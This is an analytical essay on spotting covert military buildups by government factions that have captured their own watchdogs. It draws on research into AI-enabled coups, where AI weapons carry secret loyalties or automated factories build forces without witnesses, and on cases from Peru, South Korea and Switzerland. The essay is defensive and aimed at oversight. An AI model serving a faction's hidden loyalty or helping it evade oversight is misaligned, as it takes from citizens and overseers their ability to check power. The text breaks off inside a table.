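# Detecting a covert military buildup when its builders control the state's own intelligence services and regulators

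## What a hidden military buildup inside a government is

A hidden military buildup inside a government is the secret assembly of an armed force by officials who want it for themselves. In the more familiar case, a militia or cartel collects weapons while the state's intelligence services watch it, and in a working state they usually notice well before the group can threaten the government. Officials who collect weapons may command those same services, appoint their heads or set their budgets. Reporting a suspicion to the authorities is then unreliable, because the authorities may include the suspects.

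A faction is a group inside a government or its security services that tries to gain or keep power without lawful authority. It can be as small as a president and two aides. A covert buildup is the secret gathering of weapons, machines, people or money into a usable armed force. An AI-directed force consists of drones, robots or other weapons that AI systems operate with few or no human soldiers.

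A watchdog is a body inside the state that is responsible for noticing abuse, such as an auditor or a legislative committee. A watchdog is captured when the faction has bribed it, filled it with its own people, left it underfunded or kept it uninformed, so that it no longer reports against the faction. Its staff need not be corrupt, because an honest auditor who never receives a file can't report what is in it. An outside watcher is a foreign intelligence service, a journalist or an independent analyst who might do a captured watchdog's job.

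Nobody has yet found a faction that built an AI-directed force, so the evidence comes mostly from history and from related problems, such as how inspectors might find a secret data centre.

### Who would normally notice

Most states spread the work of noticing an unauthorised force over several bodies. Names and powers vary by country, but the division of labour is roughly this:

| Watchdog | What its staff normally see | What they depend on |
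|---|---|---|
| Military counterintelligence | Officers' suspicious contacts, unexplained movements of weapons, recruitment inside units | Orders and money from the defence ministry or general staff |
| Domestic intelligence | Private arms purchases, training camps, suspects' communications | A legal remit that often stops short of the armed forces |
| State auditors | Payments, contracts and stock records, often long after the event | Access to the accounts, including the secret ones |
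| Inspectors general (investigators attached to a department) | Staff complaints, internal files, odd contracts | A minister or president who can often dismiss them |
| Legislative committees | Budget requests, secret briefings, testimony | What the executive brings to them |
| Arms and export regulators | Applications to make, import or export weapons and controlled parts | Buyers who have to apply, which state agencies often do not |
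| Courts | Warrants, prosecutions, contract disputes | Somebody bringing a case |

Each of these bodies sees only part of a buildup. A regulator might see an order for explosives, and a domestic intelligence officer might hear of men training on a farm. One such fragment is usually enough to catch a private group, since whoever finds it can call the police. A faction inside the government is harder to catch because each fragment has an innocent official explanation, and the person who would put the fragments together may work for the faction.

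Existing checks on military, intelligence and surveillance powers are weak, and legislatures often lack both access and capacity, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

### What an inside faction has that a private group lacks

Legal cover is the most useful thing a faction gains from working inside a government. A private group that test-flies armed drones breaks the law from the first day, but a defence ministry can do it as part of its normal work. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made a related point in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. He compared a company boss, who would have to plant hidden loyalties in AI systems and fear discovery for years, with a president who pushes for obedient systems openly, claims a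 legitimate reason at each step and defeats opponents along the way. The faction hides the purpose of its buildup, but the hardware may be public knowledge.

A hidden buildup can also draw on public money, and the sums can be small. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as fifteen employees. It won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. That programme was lawful, but the contract was only about 0.003 percent of the roughly $1 trillion in US defence appropriations in 2026, and a covert contract of the same size would not stand out in budget totals. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the US defence secretary has also mandated quicker but riskier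 ways of acquiring frontier technology. A fast-track purchase is no sign of abuse, but fewer people may look at it before the money is spent.

Classification lets the faction decide who may know about its programmes. An auditor without clearance gets the same refusal whether a secret programme is lawful or not. The company that built an AI model may also have no record of how officials used it, because government AI contracts often require the company to retain no data, as Forethought notes.

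The faction can also punish those who talk. It can prosecute them under secrecy laws, withdraw their clearances or post them somewhere remote, and in some countries it can do much worse. A militia member who wants to leave can go to the police, but an official who wants to report a faction may find that one of its members receives the reports.

To use any of these four advantages, the faction has to work through the state's own bureaucracy, which can leave evidence. Officials sign contracts, take inventory of stores, and leave files behind when they change jobs. The advantages are also much weaker abroad, where the faction's secrecy laws and budget officers have little power.

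### The argument that AI could make a buildup fast and secret

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that private armies rarely threaten modern states because building a significant force takes many people and a long time. That makes secrecy close to impossible, and others would notice the project and shut it down long before it could challenge a national military. Much of a state's protection therefore comes from the time and number of people required, apart from any watchdog.

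AI could remove both. They argue that a single advanced AI project's systems could save time by putting more intellectual work into weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. They also argue that once AI can do physical as well as mental work, machines could design and manufacture weapons without human involvement, leaving no workers who could leak the secret. The argument holds only if the group has such AI and its opponents do not, since opponents with equal systems could keep it in check.

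The force would not have to beat the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions or fewer when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. Forethought, drawing on the political scientist Erica De Bruin, cites the sixty troops who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. A hidden force could therefore be far smaller than the army, though perhaps not quite as small as these. Small coups work largely by persuading the rest of the army that the outcome is already settled, and soldiers might be slower to stand aside for machines they had never heard of than for officers they knew.

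Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a head of state or senior military official who abuses procurement to build a personal guard and later uses it to seize power. They also describe the head of an AI company who builds up a huge base of factories and robots, then uses it to make weapons when the government intervenes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a non-state actor could build an automated military from scratch. Of the four military routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the secret buildup is the only one that does not require the state's army to have already deployed AI weapons. The others take over the existing force, either by hacking or because its AI weapons openly obey one leader (singular loyalty) or secretly serve someone else (secret loyalty).

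The argument combines two scenarios that anyone trying to detect a buildup should treat separately. In one, automated factories produce new weapons that nobody outside the group has seen. In the other, an official equips a personal guard by buying fairly ordinary weapons through fairly ordinary channels and keeping control of them. Davidson conceded on AXRP that the factory scenario depends much more on extremely capable AI. A personal guard mainly requires authority, a budget and a supplier, and rulers could assemble one long before computers existed.

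### The sceptical reply

A sceptic could object that even if AI did all the design work, an armed force would still need physical parts from outside suppliers. Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the US commercial market and over 80 percent of the world's, according to Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Some electronic components for motors have only two or three suppliers in the world. Builders of unmanned ships have to compete with AI data centres for engines from the same Caterpillar production lines. Somebody at each of these firms knows what the customer ordered, and a faction in Washington that can classify its own contract has no power to classify a Chinese motor factory's sales records.

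Weapons also have to be tested, and testing is conspicuous. US law requires field testing under realistic combat conditions. A faction could ignore the law, but it would still want to know whether its weapons worked. Past programs suggest that this takes years for complex systems. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after the Navy signed the contract in 2012 but was not ready for operations until 2019. The THAAD missile defence system went through years of failed tests between its 1992 contract and its first fielding in 2008. Better AI might shorten testing through simulation, but it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

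Drones also need crews, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that current drones were largely remote controlled and that the shift to war at machine speed would take decades. That timeline is a forecast in a fast-changing field, but as of August 2026 all the unmanned systems that Steckler surveyed in Ukraine still required at least one human pilot.

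If the faction wanted to train or run powerful AI of its own, it would need chips and electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 130 megawatts, and proposes watching power grids for such loads. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder can probably be traced too, which leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. It concludes that hiding a facility of 100,000 chips is difficult, though nobody can rule one out with full confidence. Suppliers' documents, satellite images and social media posts could also reveal a hidden data centre, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation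 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that even a carefully compartmentalised state project will probably involve many staff who could disclose it.

Together, these points make a strong reply. It does not require even one honest inspector general, because some of the people who handle the parts or photograph the sites live abroad and don't answer to any faction.

This argument is much stronger against the secret factory than against the personal guard. The industrial figures describe a major war, in which Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, and a group that wants to hold a presidential palace and a broadcasting centre would need far fewer. The LUCAS drone shows that a tiny firm can supply a working weapon quickly. Export controls can also be evaded, as Russia does when it gets Nvidia's Jetson processors for its drones through grey-market supply chains. Officials can reduce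 testing safeguards by memorandum, as the Pentagon did in May 2025 when it cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent.

The evidence on data centres applies only partly to a military buildup inside a government. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that an ordinary industrial building can receive equipment in ordinary shipments, and that staff can come and go without attracting attention. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. A faction in office might not have to hide a data centre at all, since it could use one the government already runs.

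The sceptic is right that a buildup would leave traces, and some of them would reach people whom the faction does not control. The larger difficulty is that a trace is only useful to someone who can interpret it, and it is much less certain that these people would recognise an unlawful force. A motor supplier who ships to a defence contractor sees a normal customer, and a satellite analyst who spots a new hangar on a military base sees ordinary construction.

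### Which premises hold now

The premises about authority already hold without AI, since officials can use legal cover, public money, classification and the power to punish. Cheap weapons with some autonomy are also on the market. A Ukrainian startup sells guidance modules for $300 per drone, and Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But a faction that bought such weapons now would still need pilots, mechanics and people to load munitions, any of whom could become a witness.

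The premises about factories and soldiers concern future AI. Forethought said in 2025 that its scenarios required AI far more capable than the systems of the time, able to surpass top human experts at weapons development and to run robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Software has since advanced faster than hardware, and neither production without workers nor combat without pilots has been achieved yet.

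Exclusive access is an intermediate case. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that AI companies might increasingly use their most advanced systems only internally, where power could accumulate undetected. The 2026 essay *mythos and ai enabled coups* describes Glasswing as an existing, milder version of this. Through that programme, Anthropic strengthened the defences of critical organisations before deploying a model with much better hacking abilities. Although the purpose was protective, a handful of private actors decided who got the technology. That is still far from one official holding a capability that nobody else can match.

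Forethought recommends that no small group of officials pursue powerful AI-enabled weapons research without oversight from other government bodies. This oversight only helps if those bodies are independent, so investigators must first find out which of them the faction behind the buildup does not control. The next steps are to trace money and purchases, reach insiders, and turn to journalists, foreign intelligence services and analysts who use public material. If investigators find a force, they must still establish whom it serves and under what authority, because a lawful secret unit can look exactly the same from outside.

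## How oversight bodies were neutralised in Peru, South Korea and Switzerland

Officials have stopped watchdogs from reporting on them by bribing the watchdogs, staffing them with allies or telling them nothing. Peru's intelligence chief bribed his watchdogs during the 1990s. In South Korea, the service meant to watch the army for coups took part in attempts to seize power in 1979 and 2024, both times under its own commander. Swiss officers ran a secret army for eleven years without telling parliament.

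Only the Swiss built a new force in secret. The Peruvian and South Korean officials relied on soldiers the state already had, so those cases are better evidence of how oversight bodies fail than of what a covert buildup looks like.

### Peru: watchdogs bought

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won Peru's presidency in 1990, during hyperinflation and a war with the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. He had no party organisation and few friends in the army, where Vladimiro Montesinos had contacts. The army had expelled Montesinos on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and he had later worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Fujimori made him his adviser and the de facto head of the national intelligence service, the SIN. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections returned in 1995, so Peru again had an opposition, courts and private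 television, and Montesinos paid people in all of them.

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, kept meticulous records of the bribes he paid. He made recipients sign contracts and receipts and had the meetings filmed, which gave him proof that they were complicit. The tapes also protected him from Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss a man able to ruin him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reconstructs what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was a third term for Fujimori. It draws on the receipts, contracts and videotapes, along with Peruvian press reports, court material and academic work.

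| Whom he paid | Typical monthly payment | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | 10 of 69 for a majority (he bought 17) |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 in the higher courts | About $250,000, partly a guess | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court, and a friendly judge in each sensitive case below it |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest bribes | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

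Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties, two more than he needed for a majority, and five others to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He also bribed a member of a congressional committee that was investigating the source of his money, to divert the inquiry.

The television contracts were stricter. Channel 2 agreed to let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and to broadcast nothing about presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval. His staff transcribed broadcasts around the clock to check that the owners complied. Software can now do this cheaply, so a modern faction could supervise many more such deals.

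The SIN's official budget could not have paid for all this. Congress did not supervise that budget, which had grown fifty- or sixtyfold in ten years, but by 2000 it was only about $1.5 million a month, half of what television alone cost. Montesinos made up the difference with unrecorded cash from the interior ministry and the armed forces, money skimmed from state contracts, and contributions from partners in arms deals and other illegal businesses.

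### What the prices reveal about the strongest check

McMillan and Zoido conclude from these figures that television was the strongest check on the government. They rely on revealed preference, the principle that a buyer's spending shows how much he values what he buys. A typical channel owner received about a hundred times as much as a politician or a judge, and the bribe paid to one channel was five times the total for all opposition politicians.

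They also put the argument in a simple formula. Let V(M, J) be the value to Montesinos of controlling the media (M = 1 if he does, 0 if not) and the judiciary (J, likewise). They argue that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0 and V(0, 1) = 0.

Controlling the media was worth something even without the courts, and more with them, but controlling only the courts was worth nothing because a free television channel could still expose everything. On this account, voters are the final check on a government, but a voter who learns of a crime has little reason to protest alone. When the crime is reported on television, everyone learns of it at once and knows that the others have too.

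There are several reasons to treat this comparison with caution, the most obvious being that channel owners were rich. A few thousand dollars a month was two or three times the official salary of a higher-court judge, but it would hardly have interested the owner of a television station. McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners easier to bribe.

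Bargaining power also raised the bribes Montesinos had to pay. He could replace any politician who asked for too much, because he needed only a few. He could not do that with television, since a single large channel outside the deal could harm him on its own. The price therefore depended partly on how each institution worked. Congress and the Supreme Court act by majority, so a buyer can ignore the honest minority, while any one broadcaster can publish without asking the others. The more useful finding for anyone designing oversight is probably that a watchdog whose members can each report independently costs more to capture than one whose members have to vote first.

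The judges may also have been cheap to bribe because Fujimori had already weakened them. By 1997 he had moved 73 percent of the judiciary to provisional posts, where the government could dismiss them. Low bribes to judges who feared for their jobs are weak evidence of how strong an independent court would have been. The total for judges is also uncertain, since receipts account for only about $100,000 of it and the rest is an estimate for 26 judges whose payments are missing. But even if the true total were five times the estimate, television would still have cost more than twice as much.

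The size of each bribe shows how much Montesinos thought the recipient mattered, and he was sometimes wrong. He paid no bribes to Channel N, a small cable channel, or to the serious newspapers, which he thought too few people read. He was also trying to win an election, and broadcasters matter a great deal for that. An official hiding weapons would worry more about auditors, arms regulators and military counterintelligence. The bribe records contain no market price for those, and Montesinos had little need to bribe them because he ran the intelligence service and had helped former classmates into the army's top posts.

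### How one tape got out

Montesinos punished owners who refused to sell. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, began broadcasting investigations of the SIN in 1997. He later said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over his news. The interior ministry stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders. The tactic worked, but it led to demonstrations in Lima, a condemnation from the US House of Representatives and a case before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

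On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a videotape at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to switch sides for $15,000 a month. How the tape left Montesinos's office is still unknown. Montesinos ordered the channel owners to play it down and warned them they would fall with him. Channel N, which he had never bribed, showed it repeatedly.

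The bribed channels then also broadcast the video. McMillan and Zoido suggest that by then too many people had seen or heard of it for anyone to ignore it. Kouri may have drawn more attention to it by saying on television that the money was a personal loan from Montesinos, the head of the secret police. Fujimori announced new elections within days, and in November he resigned by fax from Japan. More than 1,400 people eventually faced criminal charges over their dealings with Montesinos.

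The tape was only one of the causes. Many Peruvians already thought that year's election had been rigged, and a scandal over Jordanian rifles that ended up with Colombian guerrillas had broken a few weeks earlier. The tape gave them proof, and they saw it because Montesinos had not bought Channel N, which broadcast it. The channel had only tens of thousands of viewers and belonged to El Comercio, a profitable newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. Montesinos may have left the channel alone because he thought it harmless or because he knew the family would not sell.

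### South Korea: the coup watch under its own commander

In 1977 South Korea set up the Defense Security Command, a military counterintelligence service whose work included watching the army for plots. In October 1979 the head of the civilian intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead. The command's chief, Major General Chun Doo-hwan, took charge of the investigation, which gave him a legal pretext to arrest almost anyone.

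On 12 December Chun's men seized the army chief of staff without the president's approval. Chun's friends from Hanahoe, a private club of military academy graduates, brought troops into Seoul. The plotters used the command's wiretaps to listen as loyal generals tried to organise resistance. Chun became president the following year and stayed in office until 1988.

A faction that controls a counterintelligence service gains more than the silence it would get from a bribed auditor. It can also use the service against officers who are likely to resist, because the service already knows who they are and has the power to detain them.

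Later governments tried several times to curb the command's powers. Hwang (2026) describes this history in *South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years*. Reforms followed a scandal over spying on civilians in the early 1990s. President Moon Jae-in downgraded the service in 2018, after it emerged that its officers had drafted martial law plans the year before. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, restored its powers in 2022 and renamed it the Defense Counterintelligence Command. Park Sun-won, a lawmaker from the party opposed to Yoon, later said that it had brought back 12 of 47 functions that earlier reforms had abolished. A service quietly regaining powers it lost after a scandal deserves attention, even when the source is partisan, as Park is.

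Yoon then appointed people he knew to key posts. Kim Yong-hyun, who became defence minister in September 2024, Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, who commanded the military counterintelligence service from late 2023, and the interior minister had all attended Yoon's old high school, Chungam in Seoul. The appointments were legal, and presidents commonly choose people they trust. But an officer who wanted to report the president or the defence minister to military counterintelligence would have had to go to a service run by their friend.

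Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Troops went to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission, and officers organised teams to arrest politicians. The order lasted about six hours, until the Assembly managed to meet and vote it down. Yoon maintains that he only wanted to warn an opposition-controlled parliament (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026), but the trial court found that he was trying to paralyse it and arrest leading politicians.

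### When the preparations began

Investigators and judges disagree about when the planning started, so it is unclear how much time anyone had to notice it. Cho Eun-suk, the first special counsel on the case, argued that Yoon and Kim had begun before October 2023. A later special counsel team, under Kwon Chang-young, told reporters in March 2026 that it had confirmed signs of preparation inside the Defense Counterintelligence Command from the first half of 2024, but did not describe them. The district court that convicted Yoon in February 2026 ruled that he had decided to declare martial law only two days beforehand. All three dates appear in The Korea Times' *Special counsel finds signs of martial law preparations since early 2024*.

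These claims may be compatible, because a command can draw up plans months before a president decides to use them. In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang, and the defence ministry in Seoul would not confirm it. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court ruled that Yoon had approved a drone operation to provoke the North and create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). If that is right, Yoon was at least keeping the option open two months before he declared martial law, whenever he made the final decision.

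The drone operation is also the closest of these cases to the use of AI-directed forces. Yoon did not need to build anything, because the armed forces already had a Drone Operations Command and he was commander-in-chief. North Korea's government reported the flights publicly, but few people in Seoul had any reason to believe it.

### The warnings of August 2024

In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, a senior lawmaker in the opposition Democratic Party, said publicly that the government was preparing for martial law. He pointed to Kim Yong-hyun's nomination as defence minister and to the school friends in sensitive posts. The party's leader, Lee Jae Myung, raised the possibility on 1 September. Yoon's office dismissed it as agitation and challenged him to produce evidence. At his confirmation hearing on 2 September, Kim Yong-hyun told lawmakers that martial law did not suit the times and asked whether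 the army would even obey such an order. Opposition lawmakers proposed tighter rules on martial law that month, but had not passed them when Yoon declared it in December.

The opposition lawmakers' warning was correct, but it was easy to dismiss. It rested entirely on public information about a pattern of appointments, and the lawmakers could show no document or witness. Opposition parties also accuse governments of many things that turn out to be false, so a neutral observer in September 2024 could reasonably have thought the warning was probably wrong. Yoon did not control the legislature, but the bodies that might have checked the suspicion from inside the armed forces answered to the suspects.

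South Korean lawmakers had spent months discussing martial law, which may have helped them believe it sooner when it came. That night, 190 of them reached the chamber to vote, some by climbing the fence.

### Soldiers who hung back

Yoon controlled the commanders he needed, but their troops were less reliable. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office in April 2025, said the Assembly was able to vote quickly to lift martial law because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. An officer of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had told follow-on troops to wait short of the Assembly. Some counterintelligence officers on their way to the election commission held back after their command's lawyers questioned whether the operation was legal.

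In 2024 the watchdog's failure mattered less than it could have, because Yoon still needed thousands of people further down the chain of command to cooperate. Automation would change this more than anything else in the case. Drones would not hesitate outside a parliament or seek a lawyer's opinion unless their designers had built in some equivalent. If machines had promptly carried out Yoon's orders, the 190 lawmakers might never have got into the National Assembly.

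### The verdicts and the end of the command

In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders for their roles in the insurrection (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). Yeo received the longest term, 18 years. The judges found that he had known from his meetings with Yoon and Kim before the declaration that the purpose was illegal. The head of the Defense Intelligence Command, a separate service, received 12 years. The others had led the Capital Defense Command, the Army Special Warfare Command and the army itself.

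Counterbalancing is the practice of keeping several armed or intelligence services that do not answer to one another, so that each can check the rest. South Korea had several such commands around its capital on paper, but their leaders all answered to the same minister and president, and all five took part.

Cho Tae-yong, the former director of South Korea's civilian intelligence service, was convicted on charges linked to the martial law bid. An appeals court raised his sentence to two and a half years in August, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court increases ex-spy chief's sentence to 2 1/2 years* (2026).

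Yoon was sentenced to life imprisonment in February for leading the insurrection. Prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty, and the court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In the drone case, the December appeal ruling cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 and Yeo's from 15 to 10. China Daily's *ROK Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has also upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for obstructing justice and abusing his power.

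The core of the plot is well established, but who else was involved is still in dispute, and courts have not accepted every accusation. In October a Seoul court acquitted two former generals of involvement in planning at a fast-food restaurant hours before martial law was declared, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026). In November the Supreme Court overturned the former prime minister's 15-year sentence for aiding the declaration, according to The New Indian Express' *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026).

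The government has since abolished the command. In January 2026 a defence ministry committee proposed dismantling it, moving its investigators elsewhere, putting a civilian in charge of a smaller counterintelligence agency and requiring regular reports to the National Assembly. The ministry adopted a version of the plan in June and launched the successor on 3 August (Bahk, 2026, *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters*).

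It is uncertain whether this will prevent a third attempt. One military official told Hwang that under the January plan a single official beneath the defence minister would still control all the redistributed powers. That would leave control concentrated under the defence minister, who in 2024 was one of the plotters. A security expert had the opposite concern, that dividing the work might stall cases as one agency handed them to the next.

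The final version also removes powers that a service would need to notice the next group of plotting officers. 파이낸셜뉴스's *방첩사 49년 만에 해체…방첩·수사·보안 기능 분산 이관* (2026), a report in a Seoul business daily, lists monitoring officers' activities and collecting information on their misconduct among the functions that the ministry ended. Successive commanders had misused those powers for decades.

### Switzerland: a secret army that parliament had never heard of

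Projekt-26, or P-26, was Switzerland's stay-behind army, a network that would remain in place after an invasion and resist the occupiers. Several European countries had one during the Cold War. P-26 was part of the Swiss army's intelligence service and had weapons caches, encrypted radios and members who trained in Britain.

P-26 was small, with its membership usually put at about 400. The parliamentary inquiry that exposed it estimated that an earlier version had at most 1,000 members in 30 to 50 centres, but could not give a more exact figure because recruits had been allowed to recruit others.

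In 1979 the chief of the general staff, Hans Senn, told the government that the existing network cost only one million Swiss francs a year, which the army hid in its spending. But in 1987 P-26 acquired radio stations worth around 15 million francs, fifteen times that yearly sum. An AI-directed force would spend an even larger share of its money on hardware.

P-26 had a weak legal basis. In 1956 a member of the Swiss parliament asked what preparations could be made for popular resistance, if necessary outside the army. The defence minister answered that the possibilities were limited. Senior officers nevertheless treated the question as their legal basis, according to a former chief of staff who spoke to deputies in 1990. They gained a firmer basis in 1973, when the government stated in its published security strategy that an occupier should meet active resistance and that preparations were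 under way. The name P-26 alludes to a paragraph of that document. But no law created the organisation, and no parliamentary committee approved its budget or knew who ran it.

Ministers were partly informed. When Senn briefed the seven members of the government in September 1979, they listened and said nothing. He took their silence as consent, but it also allowed them to deny later that they had approved anything. The third method, keeping watchdogs uninformed, may therefore need some cooperation from officials who prefer not to know.

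Parliament had one earlier chance to oversee the network. In November 1979 Austrian police arrested a Swiss agent who was spying on military manoeuvres, and the scandal forced out Colonel Albert Bachmann, who ran both the agent and the stay-behind network. A parliamentary commission reported in 1981 that the network's task was legitimate but that internal control had been insufficient. The general staff meanwhile rebuilt the network as P-26 under a new commander, Efrem Cattelan, and someone destroyed almost all the older organisation's documents at about the same time. Parliament then lost sight of the network for nine years.

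The second discovery came by accident, after the Swiss learned in 1989 that their federal police kept files on 900,000 people, in a country of about seven million. In March 1990 parliament set up a commission to find out whether the defence ministry had secret files as well. While looking for them, the commission found P-26 and a secret intelligence service, P-27. In November, a few weeks after Italy's prime minister had revealed a similar network in his country, the commission published its findings and the government dissolved P-26.

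At least one witness had been willing to talk. Herbert Alboth, who had served in the earlier network, wrote to the defence minister on 1 March 1990 and offered to reveal everything he knew. Someone stabbed him to death in his flat the next month. Police never solved the killing, and nobody has established that it was connected to his offer.

The members of P-26 denied wrongdoing. They said they had prepared for a foreign occupation, as the 1973 strategy required, and would have acted only after one began. They argued that secrecy was unavoidable because an invader could round up a resistance network disclosed in a budget. This is a reasonable defence of having such a force, and the 1981 commission had accepted much of it, but it is a weaker defence of having no elected body supervise it. Pierre Cornu, a judge who investigated P-26's foreign links in 1991, concluded that it had lacked both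 political and legal legitimacy. He also found that British officials had signed training agreements with it without the Swiss government's knowledge.

Helmut Hubacher, a former leader of the Social Democrats, made a graver accusation. He said that P-26 also had a mandate to act if the left won an election. Its officers denied this, and large parts of Cornu's report remain classified until 2041. No evidence has emerged that P-26 ever planned to seize power, so it was probably not a faction in the sense used here. But it had armed men, hidden weapons and an unacknowledged budget that parliament did not detect for eleven years, and it would have been no easier to detect if it had planned to seize power.

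### What each method leaves untouched

People who take bribes still know what they knew before. Montesinos had to tell each politician and broadcaster what he wanted, so every deal created another person who could prove it, and courts used his own records to convict many of them. Some people also refuse bribes, or the briber thinks them too unimportant to pay. In Peru these were a family newspaper and its cable channel. An investigator who suspects bribery can therefore start with people who have refused an offer or suddenly lost a licence, a post or a lawsuit, as Ivcher did.

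Staffing an oversight body with allies costs less than bribing its members and leaves no record of payments, but the appointments are usually public. Kim Min-seok could read about Yoon's in a newspaper. A leader can also use this method only on posts he has the power to fill. Yoon could choose the head of counterintelligence but not the members of the National Assembly, and he had no time to replace every colonel and military lawyer serving under his allies.

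An oversight body that is kept uninformed stays honest and retains all its legal powers, so this method is fragile. Switzerland's P-26 lasted only eight months after a commission with real authority began examining the ministry's secrets. But an uninformed body does not know what to ask. The Swiss commission succeeded because its mandate was broad enough to cover things nobody had suspected, and broad inquiries usually begin only after a scandal.

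A faction can combine these methods. Montesinos bribed members of Congress and television owners, relied on old classmates in the army and drew on a secret budget that Congress never examined. A legislator who took no bribes might still have no access to the accounts, and an officer who saw them might owe Montesinos a promotion. An investigator therefore has to check who pays each oversight body, who appoints its leaders and what it is allowed to see, because a body that is independent in one of these respects may not be in the others.

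## Testing whether a watchdog is still independent

An investigator who suspects a faction has to decide which watchdogs to trust before showing any of them the evidence. The investigator can learn more from laws, budgets, staff lists and published reports than from asking the watchdogs directly, because an auditor who works for the faction will also claim to be independent. Most of these documents are public in many countries.

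### Five questions about any watchdog

1. Who appoints its head, and who can dismiss them? The power to dismiss usually matters more. A president's appointee may still publish a damaging report if the president can't fire him for it, while an acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason to be careful.
2. Who funds it? An official can starve a watchdog without cutting its formal budget, by delaying payments or leaving posts empty. The number of people actually at work is a better guide than the sum in the budget.
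3. Where does its information come from? Inspectors who can enter a depot and count the crates are much harder to fool than inspectors who read a list that the ministry has sent them.
4. Whom may it tell? A watchdog that may report only to the defence minister is useless against the defence minister. The investigator should look for a legal right to go to parliament, a court or the public without anyone's permission.
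5. Has it lately published anything its superiors disliked? Officials can ignore the rules that answer the other questions, so it helps to know what the staff have actually done.

The answers depend on the suspect. A police service may be fully independent of the army but still answer to the president, so it is a good place to report a general but not the president. The investigator should go through the questions once for each suspected official and note every point where that official, or somebody he can fire, could stop the evidence. One such point can be enough. The Swiss parliament was free to expose P-26, but for years it didn't know about it. A watchdog with no such point offers an independent path, meaning a route for evidence that the faction cannot block, alter, impersonate or revoke.

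A watchdog's publication record is the easiest evidence to misread. A faction could let an auditor criticise catering contracts for years, and those reports would prove little about how the auditor would treat a secret weapons programme. The best evidence of independence is a recent report on a related subject, such as munitions stocks or classified spending, that a minister tried to stop or publicly denied. A watchdog that publishes no criticism may still be independent, since a small office may have found nothing wrong.

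### The arithmetic of shared control

Suppose a country has four watchdogs, and each has a 40 percent chance of noticing a covert buildup in a given year. (The figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it.) If the four work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one notices is about 87 percent. Now suppose that three of them answer to one official whom the faction controls. He can suppress whatever those three find, so the chance that a watchdog notices the buildup and can report it drops to 40 percent, even though the country still formally has four watchdogs.

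Usually nobody knows whether the faction controls that official. If c is the probability that it does, the chance that a watchdog notices the buildup and can report it is

1 − 0.6 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.6³]

| Chance that the faction controls the shared official | Chance that a watchdog notices and can report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
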